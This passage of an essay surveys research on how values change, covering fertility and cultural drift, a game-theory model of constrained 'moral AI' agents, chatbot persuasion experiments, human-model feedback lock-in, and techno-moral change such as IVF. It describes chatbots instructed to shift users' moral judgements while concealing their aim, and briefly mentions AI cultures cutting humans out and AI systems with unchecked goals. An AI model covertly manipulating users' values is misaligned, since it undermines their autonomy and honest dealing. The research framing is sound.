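It is also unclear for whom cultural drift is a problem. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an online post about one of his talks, points out that if the Amish replace a culture that has too few children, selection is working as it should. Hanson replied that people value parts of their culture that would be lost, and that Romans who liked Roman culture had the same reason to resist its replacement by a Christian one. That is a good reason to care, but it comes from the threatened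 culture's values, not from the theory of selection. A norm can be maladaptive and still be worth having, and people might knowingly choose small families and accept the consequences.

### Do fast-growing groups keep their values?

The forecast also assumes that the Amish will keep their way of life when there are billions of them. Among other possibilities, one commenter on the post suggests that growing groups might rediscover liberal values and split, with the liberal branches becoming the majority.

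Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, work out how many children a group can afford to lose. Let *F* be the average number of daughters that a woman in a high-fertility group has, and let *p* be the share of those daughters who keep the group's preference for large families. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

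p × F < 1

If women who hold the preference have 1.2 daughters each and 80% of those daughters keep it, the group shrinks by 4% every generation (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96), even though it has more than enough children to replace itself.

A group can shrink and still become a larger part of the population. Suppose people outside this group have an average of only 0.33 daughters each, and their daughters never join it. Under the same equations, the group would eventually settle at about 72% of the population, so most people would hold its values even as the population shrank.

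The Amish are far from shrinking. Henry Harpending and Gregory Cochran, quoted in a reader's comment on *retrospective on shall the religious inherit the earth*, report more than six children per family and say that 10 to 15% of young people leave, down from an earlier 18 to 24%. With three daughters per woman and 85% retention, each woman has an average of 2.55 daughters who stay Amish. At that family size, the group would shrink only if retention fell below a third. But Amish farming families tend to be larger, and rising land prices are making it harder for the Amish to farm.

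Most other groups have not retained their members so well. The retrospective checks the forecasts in a 2010 book by Eric Kaufmann, who expected large religious families to make the United States more religious. Instead, over the following decade, evangelical Protestants, Hispanic Catholics and Mormons had fewer children and kept fewer of them in the faith. Religious people in the United States and Europe have had more children than secular people for centuries, yet the secular share of the population has grown.

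Arenberg and colleagues also found that fertility is falling even in groups where it is high. It fell in 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they examined. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town, and fertility fell in every group.

Galiani and Sosa (2025), in *Composition Beats Collapse*, model parents who choose how many children to have and how much effort to put into passing on their culture. Groups that have many children, and whose children tend to keep the culture, become a larger share of the population until the total population grows again. After ten generations in the model, Islam is the world's largest religious tradition. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model by Kolk and colleagues in which low fertility lasts only if people keep inventing new ways of life that favour small families.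 People have done so for about two centuries, but that doesn't guarantee they will continue for the next three.

All these models depend on how reliably children take after their parents, and that can change. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that in France, the link between the family sizes of parents and children was twice as strong for women born in the late 1920s as for women born in the 1960s. AI could weaken the link, or strengthen it, for example if insular communities used AI to shield their children from outside influence.

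### How much birth rates have moved opinion

Birth rates have a fairly small effect on American opinion. In *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values*, Vogl and Freese (2020) used the General Social Survey to estimate how many more people opposed abortion and same-sex marriage because opponents tended to come from large families.

Suppose that one couple has a single child, who supports same-sex marriage, and another couple has three children, who all oppose it. Half of the families produced opponents, but three-quarters of the children are opponents. Vogl and Freese compared these two ways of counting across the whole sample. To count families equally, they gave each person a weight of one divided by the number of children in the family they grew up in. The effect of differential fertility is then

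Δ = Σ (actual share − reweighted share) × opposition

where the sum runs over families of each size. "Share" is the proportion of adults who grew up in a family of that size, and "opposition" is the proportion of those adults who oppose the policy.

From 2004 to 2018, 57% of respondents opposed abortion on request. Reweighting the responses to remove the link between family size and opinion lowers that to 53%. The same reweighting lowers opposition to same-sex marriage from 41% to 38%. In 2018, 54.8 million adults opposed same-sex marriage, 7.9 million more than would have without that link.

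Over the same years, opposition to same-sex marriage fell from 58% to 25%. Family size kept opposition a few points higher than it would otherwise have been, but did little to slow the fall. Those few points stayed roughly the same as the total shrank, so they made up a growing share of the remaining opposition.

The surveys recorded adults' own views, so the estimate doesn't depend on whether they agreed with their parents. But it assumes that people from families of a given size would think the same if large families became rarer, and parents with fewer children might bring them up differently. Using the result to forecast the next generation also requires assuming that children will keep resembling their parents about as much as they do now.

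Children already resemble their parents only in part. Opposition was 28 to 40 percentage points higher among parents of seven children than among childless people, but the widest gap by number of siblings was 24 to 25 points. The smaller gap by siblings is consistent with some children of conservative parents becoming more liberal, although the two comparisons involve different people.

Religion and education together explained most of the link between family size and these views. Opinions on taxes, immigration and guns were more weakly linked to family size, sometimes in the opposite direction. Birth rates would therefore change attitudes to AI only if those attitudes were correlated with something that large families pass on, such as religious belief.

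Differences between countries matter more for the world as a whole. Akaliyski, Bowen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism*, scored support for women's equality in work, education and politics from 0 to 100 in 78 countries. Between 1995 and 2022, the average country's score rose from 52.1 to 62.5, but the average adult's rose only from 52.7 to 55.2. Populations grew faster in countries with lower scores. If every country had kept its 1995 share of the world's adults, the average adult's score would have reached 57.0, so differences in population growth cancelled 1.8 points of the rise. Most of the gap between the average country and the average adult arose because support rose less, or fell, in many of the countries where most people live.

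Within countries, women with less egalitarian views had about 0.17 more children and started their families about a year and a half earlier. Having children earlier speeds up cultural change because the children reach adulthood sooner. But the study has little data from Africa and the Middle East, where populations are growing fastest, and it can't show that the views caused the larger families.

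### AI as Hanson's remedy

Birth rates work too slowly to save the culture that Hanson wants to preserve. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he hopes that human-level AI will arrive before that culture declines. He says most people oppose letting markets control much more of human life but seem more willing to let markets control AI systems. Companies would copy the AI systems that did well and drop the others, so AI cultures would face the strong selection that human cultures have lost.

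Hanson thinks public feeling could prevent this in two ways. People who love AI too much might give it rights that protect it from competition. People who fear it too much might make it follow human culture, so that no separate AI cultures could develop. Elsewhere he treats this fear as a fear of the future itself. He would prefer people to see AI as acceptable, but neither sacred nor evil.

His remedy therefore conflicts with many forms of partnership between humans and AI. A supervised tool takes its norms from the people who direct it, so it adds no new culture for selection to act on. A reader of his post asked why people should want more adaptive AI cultures, since the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. Markets would select for AI systems that earn money, which might not preserve anything people now value. Even if they did, human norms would keep drifting unless people copied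 the AI systems.

### When AI that can only cooperate makes people less cooperative

AI could also change which human values succeed. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model a world in which people act through AI agents and choose how constrained those agents are. Two people meet at random, perhaps to work on a joint project, and each can cooperate or defect (take advantage of the other). Each person's material payoff depends on both choices:

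| | The other person cooperates | The other person defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| You defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

*Selfish* people care only about these payoffs, so they always defect, because defecting gives them a higher payoff whatever the other person does. *Conditional cooperators* get extra satisfaction, *b* = 3, when both sides cooperate. Mutual cooperation is worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they would get by exploiting a cooperative partner. Nobody can tell which type another person is.

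A conditional cooperator must decide whether to take the risk. If the other person cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 6*q* on average and defecting is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is one half. In general, the threshold is

κ = (P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S) = (1 − 0) / (3 + 3 − 5 + 1 − 0) = 1/2

Selfish people never cooperate, so the chance that a partner cooperates cannot exceed the share of conditional cooperators in the population. If that share is 40%, everyone defects and earns 1, so nobody could tell the conditional cooperators from the selfish people by their behaviour.

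Ao and Wu then introduce two kinds of AI agent. An *unconstrained AI* can cooperate or defect, as its user prefers, while a *moral AI* can only cooperate. "Moral" refers only to this restriction, so the AI needs no values of its own. Each person sees which kind the other has chosen before the agents act.

A moral AI can be worth choosing even when most people are selfish, because conditional cooperators know that it will cooperate and so cooperate too. Suppose that nobody else uses one. If the other person is a conditional cooperator, choosing a moral AI turns mutual defection into mutual cooperation, and the user gains 5. If the other person is selfish, the user gets 0 instead of 1. With a share *x* of conditional cooperators, the user gains on average when 5*x* > 1 − *x*, which means when *x* is above one sixth.

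Selfish people do better with an unconstrained AI, which lets them exploit everyone who has a moral one. Some conditional cooperators also keep an unconstrained AI. As more of them switch, the people still using unconstrained AI are increasingly selfish, and a moral AI is a worse bet against them. Ao and Wu's formulas give these results at different shares of conditional cooperators:

| Conditional cooperators | People using moral AI | Average payoff of conditional cooperators | Average payoff of selfish people |
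|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 16% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The payoffs leave out the extra satisfaction from cooperating because the model assumes that the type with the higher material payoff becomes more common. When 40% of people are conditional cooperators, moral AI raises both types' payoffs above the 1 they would earn without it, but selfish people gain much more. Conditional cooperators therefore become rarer, which makes moral AI less attractive to those who remain. Their share stops falling at one sixth, when nobody uses moral AI and everyone defects again. Without moral AI, both types would have earned the same and the share would have stayed at 40%.

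If people can see each other's AI only some of the time, a moral AI brings less cooperation and people give it up sooner. With an 80% chance of seeing it, the decline stops when conditional cooperators are still about 21% of the population. If a moral AI instead lets its user defect 10% of the time, it remains attractive for longer and their share falls to about 15.5%.

The outcome can improve if people are allowed to refuse to deal with each other. Suppose everyone uses a moral AI and turns away anyone who doesn't. Selfish people then choose a moral AI too, because otherwise nobody will deal with them. Everyone earns 3, and conditional cooperators stop declining.

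But the right to refuse doesn't guarantee this outcome. If walking away yields less than the payoff of 1 from mutual defection, the original pattern can also persist. A conditional cooperator who has a moral AI and meets someone with an unconstrained one may still accept the deal, because the small chance that the other person will cooperate makes it better than walking away. No outcome in the model gives conditional cooperators a material advantage, so refusal can at best stop their decline. A marketplace that admitted only agents with verified constraints would make the good outcome more likely, because nobody would have to rely on strangers to refuse unconstrained agents.

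Ao and Wu offer a theory with illustrative numbers and do not test it on data. In their model, each pair meets only once, so nobody can build a reputation or punish a cheat. The moral AI cooperates even with known exploiters, whereas a better design might cooperate only with agents that do the same. The model also leaves out laws, schools, religion and any direct effect that using AI might have on a person's character.

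The assumption that people with higher material payoffs become more common is plausible if others imitate success, but less so if values spread through births. In Vogl and Freese's data, high-school dropouts averaged 5.8 siblings and people with postgraduate degrees averaged 2.5, so the people who do best economically do not seem to come from the largest families.

### Could values and competition come apart?

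In all these arguments, competition favours some values over others. People who value hard work may outcompete people who value leisure, and selfish people may outcompete cooperators. But an agent that understands this could delay acting on its values. Someone who loves leisure could work hard for thirty years, save the money and then retire. In the same way, a capable AI system with almost any goal could gather resources as efficiently as its rivals and use them for its goal later. Competition would then determine how agents behave for a while but not their ultimate values, and the values agents held when they became this capable might last indefinitely.

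The plan works only if the agent still has the same goal when the time comes to spend. The person who loved leisure may come to love work after thirty years of working hard. A growing organisation has to hand power to successors, who may want something else. Colonies have broken away from the countries that founded them, and some became more powerful than those countries.

Keeping successors loyal also has disadvantages. Parents who keep their children away from outside ideas may protect the family's faith but harm the children's careers. An AI developer that checks whether each new system shares the old one's goals will release it later than a rival that doesn't check. Agents that care little what their successors value avoid these disadvantages, so competition may favour them. Values would then keep changing even among agents that plan far ahead.

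Those who expect competition to stop shaping values reply that AI systems don't age and die as people do, and that it may be possible to copy their goals exactly. If checking a successor's goals became easy and reliable, skipping the check would bring little advantage. But the most profitable new designs may differ most from earlier systems, which would make them the hardest to check. A single dominant power could forbid races to build unchecked systems, but its own parts might still compete with each other.

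Even endless competition may not lead everyone to the same values, because an agent's competitive environment consists largely of other agents. In Ao and Wu's model, when people can refuse to deal with each other, the same population with the same payoffs can end up with everyone cooperating or with selfish people exploiting the rest. The outcome depends on what people expect others to accept.

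## How AI could change people's values or hold them still

Birth rates and competition change a society's values slowly, and mostly without persuasion. AI can act more directly, because people now ask chatbots what is right and who is to blame. A chatbot that argues for a moral view may persuade its users. But chatbots also learn from what people write, and if they mostly repeat people's views back to them, those views may become harder to change. AI could also help a community keep other views out.

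### Moving moral judgements in five minutes

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues tested whether a short conversation can shift a moral judgement. They recruited 53 participants at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of about 23. In each of eight rounds, participants read a description of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler. They rated how immoral the act was and how much punishment it deserved, on scales from 1 to 9, then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. In four rounds the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating, and in the other four it chatted about something harmless, such as cats and dogs.

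If a participant's first rating was above 5, the chatbot was instructed to encourage leniency, for example by bringing up the pressure the wrongdoer was under. If the rating was below 5, it was instructed to encourage strictness, for example by bringing up the people who might suffer. It was also instructed not to reveal what it was doing. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts again.

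| Average immorality rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed towards leniency (the same 26) | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Pushed towards leniency (all 47) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Harmless conversation (all 47) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The result for strictness is based on only 26 people, because only they had given a rating low enough for the chatbot to push up. Punishment ratings moved less. Overall, they shifted slightly in the chatbot's direction straight after the conversation, but two weeks later they were not clearly different from ratings after the harmless conversations. The exception was the group of 26, who two weeks later wanted harsher punishment for the acts the chatbot had presented as worse (4.25, up from 3.23).

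A weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway. Someone who gives an act an 8 in a bad mood will probably rate it lower next time, even without talking to a chatbot. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. To check for it, Teng and colleagues looked at acts that people had rated just as high or low before a harmless conversation. Those ratings hardly moved in five minutes, so the immediate effect is probably real. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings fell too, so some of the leniency that remained at the follow-up would have appeared without any persuasion.

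The researchers suggest that the effect grew over the two weeks. But in the full sample, average ratings fell by 0.17 points between the end of the session and the follow-up, both for acts the chatbot had excused and for acts it had never discussed. Choosing the direction by coin toss would have been a better test, because some people with high ratings would have heard arguments for even higher ones. The experiment doesn't show that a chatbot can push anyone towards an extreme.

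The ratings are also closer to attitudes than to values, because a participant may still think favouritism is wrong but imagine the manager's situation differently.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, measured moral judgment more generally and did assign the direction of influence at random. They built two chatbots from the same OpenAI model. One reasoned from moral rules, such as never deliberately sacrificing an innocent person, and the other from what would leave people best off overall. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again, and two weeks after that they judged them once more alone. The researchers used each person's answers to all 20 dilemmas to estimate how strongly that person relied on rules and, separately, on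 outcomes.

Right after the conversations, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rules than those who had talked to the outcome-based one, who scored 0.98 higher on outcomes. Two weeks later the gaps had narrowed to 0.53 and 0.73. Each chatbot strengthened the kind of reasoning it used without measurably weakening the other kind. People seem to have given one consideration more weight while keeping the other, which is close to a change in how they rank their values. In a second experiment, the shifts carried over to people's opinions of social and political policies.

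Participants in the first experiment judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may just have remembered what they had concluded with the chatbot. Two weeks is also a short time, and the changes might not last. Most of the changed answers in Kiley and Vaisey's panels later drifted back.

### When people ask for a verdict

Both research teams told their chatbots what to argue for. Ordinary chatbots have no such instructions, but their users often ask them for moral advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, from one week in December 2025, for signs that such advice distorts people's values. Claude is made by Anthropic, where the study's lead researchers worked.

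The researchers count a value judgement as distorted if it is not true to the person's own values. In one of their examples, someone who thinks a forest matters discusses a building project with an AI and comes to believe that economic needs should come first, without noticing the pressure. The researchers could seldom tell from a conversation what a person's values were beforehand, so they mainly measured the *potential* for distortion, which arises when people hand moral judgements over to the AI.

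A Claude model rated the conversations' potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a mild case, someone asks whether it was wrong to stop replying to a person after three dates, and the chatbot says yes. In a severe case, someone says they trust the AI's judgement more than their own and asks it about their divorce, their children and their career. When checked against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level, though on a four-level scale that allows a lot of disagreement.

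According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the potential for distorted value judgements was severe in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, moderate in 1 in 210 and mild in 1 in 70. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the potential would be severe in about 48,000. Most often, people asked the chatbot to judge somebody in their life or their own behaviour, and they rarely argued with the answer, though the chatbot had not tried to convert them.

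Sharma and colleagues classed some changes of mind as moral learning rather than harm. They did so when someone weighed what the AI said, objected to parts of it and reached a view they regarded as their own, or when someone changed their judgement after the AI corrected a factual mistake. They counted a case as actual distortion only if the conversation showed that the user had adopted a moral view because of the AI and later regretted or rejected it for that reason. They found no such case among the 1.5 million conversations.

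That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because few people go back to a chatbot to tell it they regret adopting its values. Looking for regret would also miss anyone who changed completely and was happy about it. Regret shows only what a person thinks afterwards, which is not enough to tell value drift from endorsed change. For that, researchers would need to know people's values before the conversations, as Lyu and colleagues did, and then follow those people for much longer.

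### The loop between people and models

If chatbots can change people's views, they can also reinforce views they learned from people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop. Developers train models on what people write and prefer. People talk to the models and become more confident in the views they hear. Developers then train new models on what those people write. If this continues, alternative views may become rare and the common ones very hard to change.

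The researchers show how this could happen with a mathematical model in which people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person collects some evidence and tells a chatbot what they believe. The chatbot combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, and each person treats it as independent confirmation, although their own belief went into it. They come back more confident, and the chatbot counts the same evidence again. The group becomes locked into a false belief if

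(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here *N* − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the chatbot gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as reliable as one's own.

Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.12. The left side is then 1.44, so recycled confidence grows by 44% each time beliefs go round the loop. After ten rounds it is 38 times as large, while new evidence has accumulated at a steady rate. An early error therefore outweighs everything people learn later. If trust is slightly lower, with both weights at 0.08, the left side is 0.64, so recycled confidence fades and the group eventually finds the right answer.

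The people in this model never talk to each other and never realise that the chatbot is repeating what they told it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking could weaken the loop, and that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger crowd. The model also depends on there being a correct answer, which a question such as whether machines should allocate kidneys may not have. The comparable danger for values is that people converge on one view only because they keep hearing it.

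In a simulation by Qiu and colleagues, 100 artificial agents converged in this way. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. They repeatedly consulted an authority that had learned its opinion from them, and on every topic their opinions ended up close together near one extreme.

But the agents were language models, which may not change their minds as people do. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked six models to imitate 391 people in Britain who had read Reddit comments and reconsidered their opinions. All six failed to reproduce people's starting opinions. When the models had to start from opinions they had generated themselves, they also failed to reproduce how people's opinions changed. The simulation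 illustrates how the loop might work, but it is poor evidence that people would behave the same way.

### What happened to real users

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's GPT models through a website over one year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and picked out those related to morality, politics or religion. They then measured how varied these concepts were on a scale from 0 (all identical) to 1 (all unrelated).

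If the loop narrows what people think about, variety should fall over time. It did fall among people using GPT-4, but among people using the older GPT-3.5, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts rose. The researchers suggest that people may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but doubt this explains such a large difference.

They also examined the three dates on which the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences on what people write change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on one of those dates would suggest that the switch caused it. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches. When the researchers repeated the analysis with five other measures, only two of the six showed a clear fall for the last GPT-3.5 update. One of the others pointed upwards, although that could have been chance.

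The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, to check that the falls in variety did not simply come from a change in who used the site. Among these users, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

Even a clear fall in variety would have other possible explanations. A new version has different abilities as well as newer training data, so people may use it for different things. Messages about politics would also become less varied if everyone started asking about the same election, even if they disagreed about it as much as ever. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and call for randomised experiments.

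Later experiments suggest that including people in a group of AI systems changes the outcome. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) summarises a study by Shiiku and colleagues in which groups revised stories. AI-only groups lost variety, while mixed groups of people and AI systems balanced creativity and variety better. The paper also reports early evidence from Gaubert and colleagues that opinions ended up less polarised in mixed groups.

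Experiments that use only AI systems have also had mixed results. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026), simulated users of a social media feed began to write more alike, but minority views did not disappear with every model. A direct test of lock-in would have to train a new model on people's changed opinions and then measure how that model affects people. Chatbot companies are in the best position to run such a test.

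### Communities that shut the world out

The feedback loop would make values more alike across a whole population. AI might also hold values still in many separate communities by making it easy for each to isolate itself.

Parents who want to keep their children within a strict faith have to work hard at it today. They check books, websites and friends, and often accept worse teaching materials because the better ones contain ideas the parents reject. Their children may then lack the qualifications and contacts for good jobs. A capable AI could write thousands of enjoyable novels that fit the faith, teach university-level mathematics without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives.

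At the same time, AI could give parents better reasons to want isolation. Companies could use AI to test new kinds of entertainment much faster and find whatever holds attention best. Today it is worth a skilled manipulator's time to study a billionaire, but if AI labour becomes cheap enough, it will be worth studying everyone. A religious leader might ask an AI how to protect a congregation and receive a detailed plan. If the congregation followed the plan, its beliefs might survive for centuries.

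This argument assumes that AI systems stay under human control and that no single person or government uses them to take power. It also assumes that everyone receives a share of the wealth AI creates, so families don't have to earn a living among outsiders and can afford to cut themselves off. Finally, it assumes that governments carry on roughly as they do now, neither forcing AI systems to present a range of views nor letting communities close themselves off completely. This last assumption fits badly with the conclusion, because other ideas can still reach a community that is only partly closed off.

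The argument also depends on what people want. Optimists expect that most people, given time and good information, would want their beliefs to follow the evidence. But a devout person whose AI tells them their faith is mistaken may switch to another AI. In Anthropic's conversations, users rated exchanges with a moderate or severe potential for distortion more highly than average. This gives the pessimists only limited support, because enjoying a chatbot's agreement about a quarrel is very different from choosing to raise one's children without exposure to outside views.

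To last for centuries, a community would have to keep nearly all its children, or have many of them. If nobody joins from outside and families are just large enough to replace themselves, a community that loses 5% of each generation shrinks to 13% of its original size after 40 generations, or about 1,000 years. If it loses 1%, it shrinks to two-thirds. The Amish lose a larger share than that and still grow, because their families are large. AI would therefore make the biggest difference to communities with small families, which would have to keep almost all their children.

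Isolation through AI also has a weakness that Amish isolation lacks. A model trained mostly on outsiders' writing may bring their moral assumptions into the novels and lessons it produces for the community. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that people can absorb a chatbot's principles by discussing individual cases with it, so children could pick up outsiders' values even if their parents blocked every forbidden topic. A community could train its own model, but it would need enough text and expertise to make a good one.

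### If people lived much longer

Even the strictest elders eventually die, and their successors may be more open to change. If AI led to treatments that let people live for centuries, the same elders might still be in charge 1,000 years from now. No such treatment exists, but one would slow the replacement of older cohorts by younger ones.

If adult life lasted 600 years instead of 60, new generations would replace old ones ten times more slowly in a stable population. A change in average opinion that now takes 30 years would take 300.

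This holds only if people also have few children. If nobody died and the population grew by 1% a year, people born after the change would make up half of it within about 70 years. Younger people could eventually outvote older people, who might try to prevent that by restricting the vote to those who were alive when lives became longer. If they succeeded, their values could dominate politics indefinitely.

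Long-lived people would also have more time to change their minds. Edelmann and colleagues found that people's answers moved by an average of 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. At that pace, someone's answers would move by seven standard deviations over 1,000 years if they kept going in the same direction, or by roughly 0.7 if the direction changed at random every decade. Nobody knows whether minds would keep changing at that pace for so long. But a leader in office for ten centuries might no longer believe what they believed at the start, unless the community also controls what its leader reads and hears.

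### What decides which effect wins

Much depends on who sets the models' values. The two chatbots in Lyu and colleagues' experiments came from the same underlying model but had different moral principles, and that difference was enough to move people in different directions. A developer could use this influence to change its users' values, and a church or government with its own chatbot could use it to keep people's values the same.

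Users also influence models through their approval. Developers often train chatbots with a *preference model*, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. If people like being told that they are right, this training could reward chatbots for confirming what their users already think. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented conversations in which users invited Claude to take over their judgement. Claude wrote 32 answers to each, and the researchers looked at which one the preference model scored highest. Choosing the highest-scoring answers made Claude neither much more nor much less likely to take over users' judgement. This kind of training therefore doesn't remove the problem, though it may not create it.

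The number of different models matters too. If most people use a few similar chatbots, a developer that changes its chatbot's principles could produce a period effect within months. This concentration also strengthens the feedback loop, because a single model learns from everyone. In Qiu and colleagues' formula, 100 people who share a chatbot can become locked in when both weights are only slightly above 0.1. If each person has a chatbot that learns from them alone, λ₁ × λ₂ has to be greater than 1, so either the person or the chatbot must give the other's views more weight than its own. Personal chatbots would therefore make it harder for a whole society to converge, though someone who trusts a chatbot's judgement above their own could still become locked in. A variety of models would not open up a closed community, and might help it find a model that suits it.

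How people use the models can matter as much as which ones they use. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 830 ideas from 83 people with 830 from a model. The people's ideas contained 196 distinct combinations of categories, while the model's contained only 85 with its default settings. When the researchers had the model take on the roles of various ordinary people and reason step by step, the number rose to 240. Models can produce more variety than people, but most users probably keep the default settings.

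People who discuss moral questions with a chatbot can ask it for a verdict or for the best case against their own view. When a user describes a quarrel, the chatbot can say who is right or ask what matters most to the user. These habits will also affect what people think of AI, because some people will ask a chatbot whether machines should make decisions without human approval. The company that shaped the chatbot's answer may be selling such machines, which is a reason to be cautious about any support for them that results.

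## How living with a technology changes what people feel about it

A chatbot that argues about right and wrong can change someone's values directly, but technologies also change moral beliefs when nobody is discussing morality. After a few years with a new machine, people have different choices, habits and expectations of one another, and something that once seemed outrageous may seem ordinary. Anyone who predicts that people will get used to autonomous AI is predicting techno-moral change of this kind, which has happened with some technologies and not with others.

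### How a technology changes moral beliefs

Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, divide technology's effects on morality into three domains: how people make decisions, how they relate to each other and how they perceive situations. They identify six mechanisms within these domains. An imaginary care robot that watches over an elderly man at night could affect morality through all six.

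| Domain | What the technology does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Adds an option | His daughter can spend the night at her own home |
| Decisions | Changes what a choice costs | Checking on him takes a glance at her phone instead of an hour's drive |
| Relationships | Creates a new relationship | He talks to the robot every evening |
| Relationships | Changes what people expect of each other | The neighbours stop feeling that they should look in |
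| Relationships | Shifts the balance of power | His daughter can watch him whenever she likes |
| Perception | Changes information, mental models and metaphors | The family starts to describe a night without the robot as leaving him alone |

Together, these effects can change who has to justify their choice. The first daughter to buy such a robot may have to explain why she isn't looking after her father herself, but once most families have one, a daughter who refuses it may have to explain why she is risking his safety. Tsjalling Swierstra, a philosopher who helped establish the idea of techno-moral change, imagined a similar shift with colleagues in 2009. If a pill against obesity were cheap and safe, people might start asking why someone hadn't taken it.

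A technology can also change what a value means. Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek (2019) studied online discussions of Google Glass, glasses with a camera and a small display, and found people working out new meanings of privacy in response to it. Such changes make new technologies hard to judge in advance. Early on, people can still change a technology but don't know which standards they will later judge it by. By the time they know, the technology may be hard to change and may already have altered those standards.

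Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel argue that some technologies are so disruptive partly because they raise questions that existing moral rules don't clearly answer. One of their examples is brain death. A ventilator can keep a person's heart beating after their brain has permanently stopped working, so doctors had to decide whether they were treating a patient or a corpse. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, points out that new concepts also influence the outcome. The ventilator created the problem, but its moral implications became clear only as people developed the concept of brain death. People have no settled concept yet for an AI system that makes decisions but isn't a person, and the one they adopt may affect what they allow it to do.

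### Life insurance and the price of a death

In early nineteenth-century America, many people thought it wrong to put a price on a death, as life insurance did. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer argues in *Human Values and the Market* that they resisted it more because of their values than because of any practical obstacle. Wives were among its strongest opponents, although the policies were meant to save widows from poverty. Some feared that betting on their husbands' deaths would tempt fate, and many saw the payout as blood money.

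Life insurance sold poorly until the 1840s, when sales rose sharply within a few years. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's summary of Zelizer's history, people once condemned life insurance as gambling with human life but came to praise it as a way to secure a family's future. Zelizer attributes this to changing attitudes to death, money, family and what a person leaves behind.

According to *Human Values and the Market*, buying life insurance became a kind of ritual for facing death. The money took on some of death's sacredness, rather than making death an ordinary commercial matter. Devotion to family survived as a value, but a good husband's duty to care for his family could now include insuring his life, which many devoted families had once found repellent.

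Greater need may explain part of the change. Reason's *When Buying Life Insurance Was Deemed Immoral*, a review of Zelizer's book, cites research by the economist Robert Fogel and others showing that life expectancy for people who survived childhood was falling after about 1840. Families therefore had more reason to insure themselves just as sales took off. The review still supports Zelizer's view that the economic benefits alone could not overcome the resistance. Widows needed money in 1820 too, but few families bought policies then. Nobody polled Americans at the time, so we know more about what they bought than how they felt about it.

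### Test-tube babies before and after 1978

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) offers better evidence, because pollsters asked about it before and after the first birth. In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and transfer the embryo to the womb. Ronald Bailey gives the usual account in Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*. In 1969, a Harris poll found that most Americans thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in England on 25 July 1978. Within weeks, a Gallup poll found that 60% of Americans approved of IVF.

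The 1969 and 1978 polls asked about different things. According to *Pandora's Baby*, Weber's review of Robin Marantz Henig's history of the subject, the 1969 poll covered artificial insemination and surrogate motherhood as well as IVF. Weber attributes the 1978 figure to the same poll, but Gallup conducted the 1978 poll and asked its own question. The wording is in the appendix to the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), which advised the US government on whether to fund IVF research. Gallup described a husband and wife using their own sperm and egg, then asked people whether they were closer to those who opposed the operation as "not natural" or to those who favoured it because it let a couple have a child they otherwise couldn't. That wording probably attracted more support than a question about test-tube babies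 in general would have.

The Center for Genetics and Society, which criticizes human cloning and "designer babies", says that people who expect the public to get used to these technologies misrepresent the history of IVF. In its view, the public greeted the first IVF birth with fascination and approval, so there was no great shift in opinion. Americans may well have disliked the idea of IVF in 1969 and warmed to it when a baby was born in 1978, but the polls can't show how many changed their minds.

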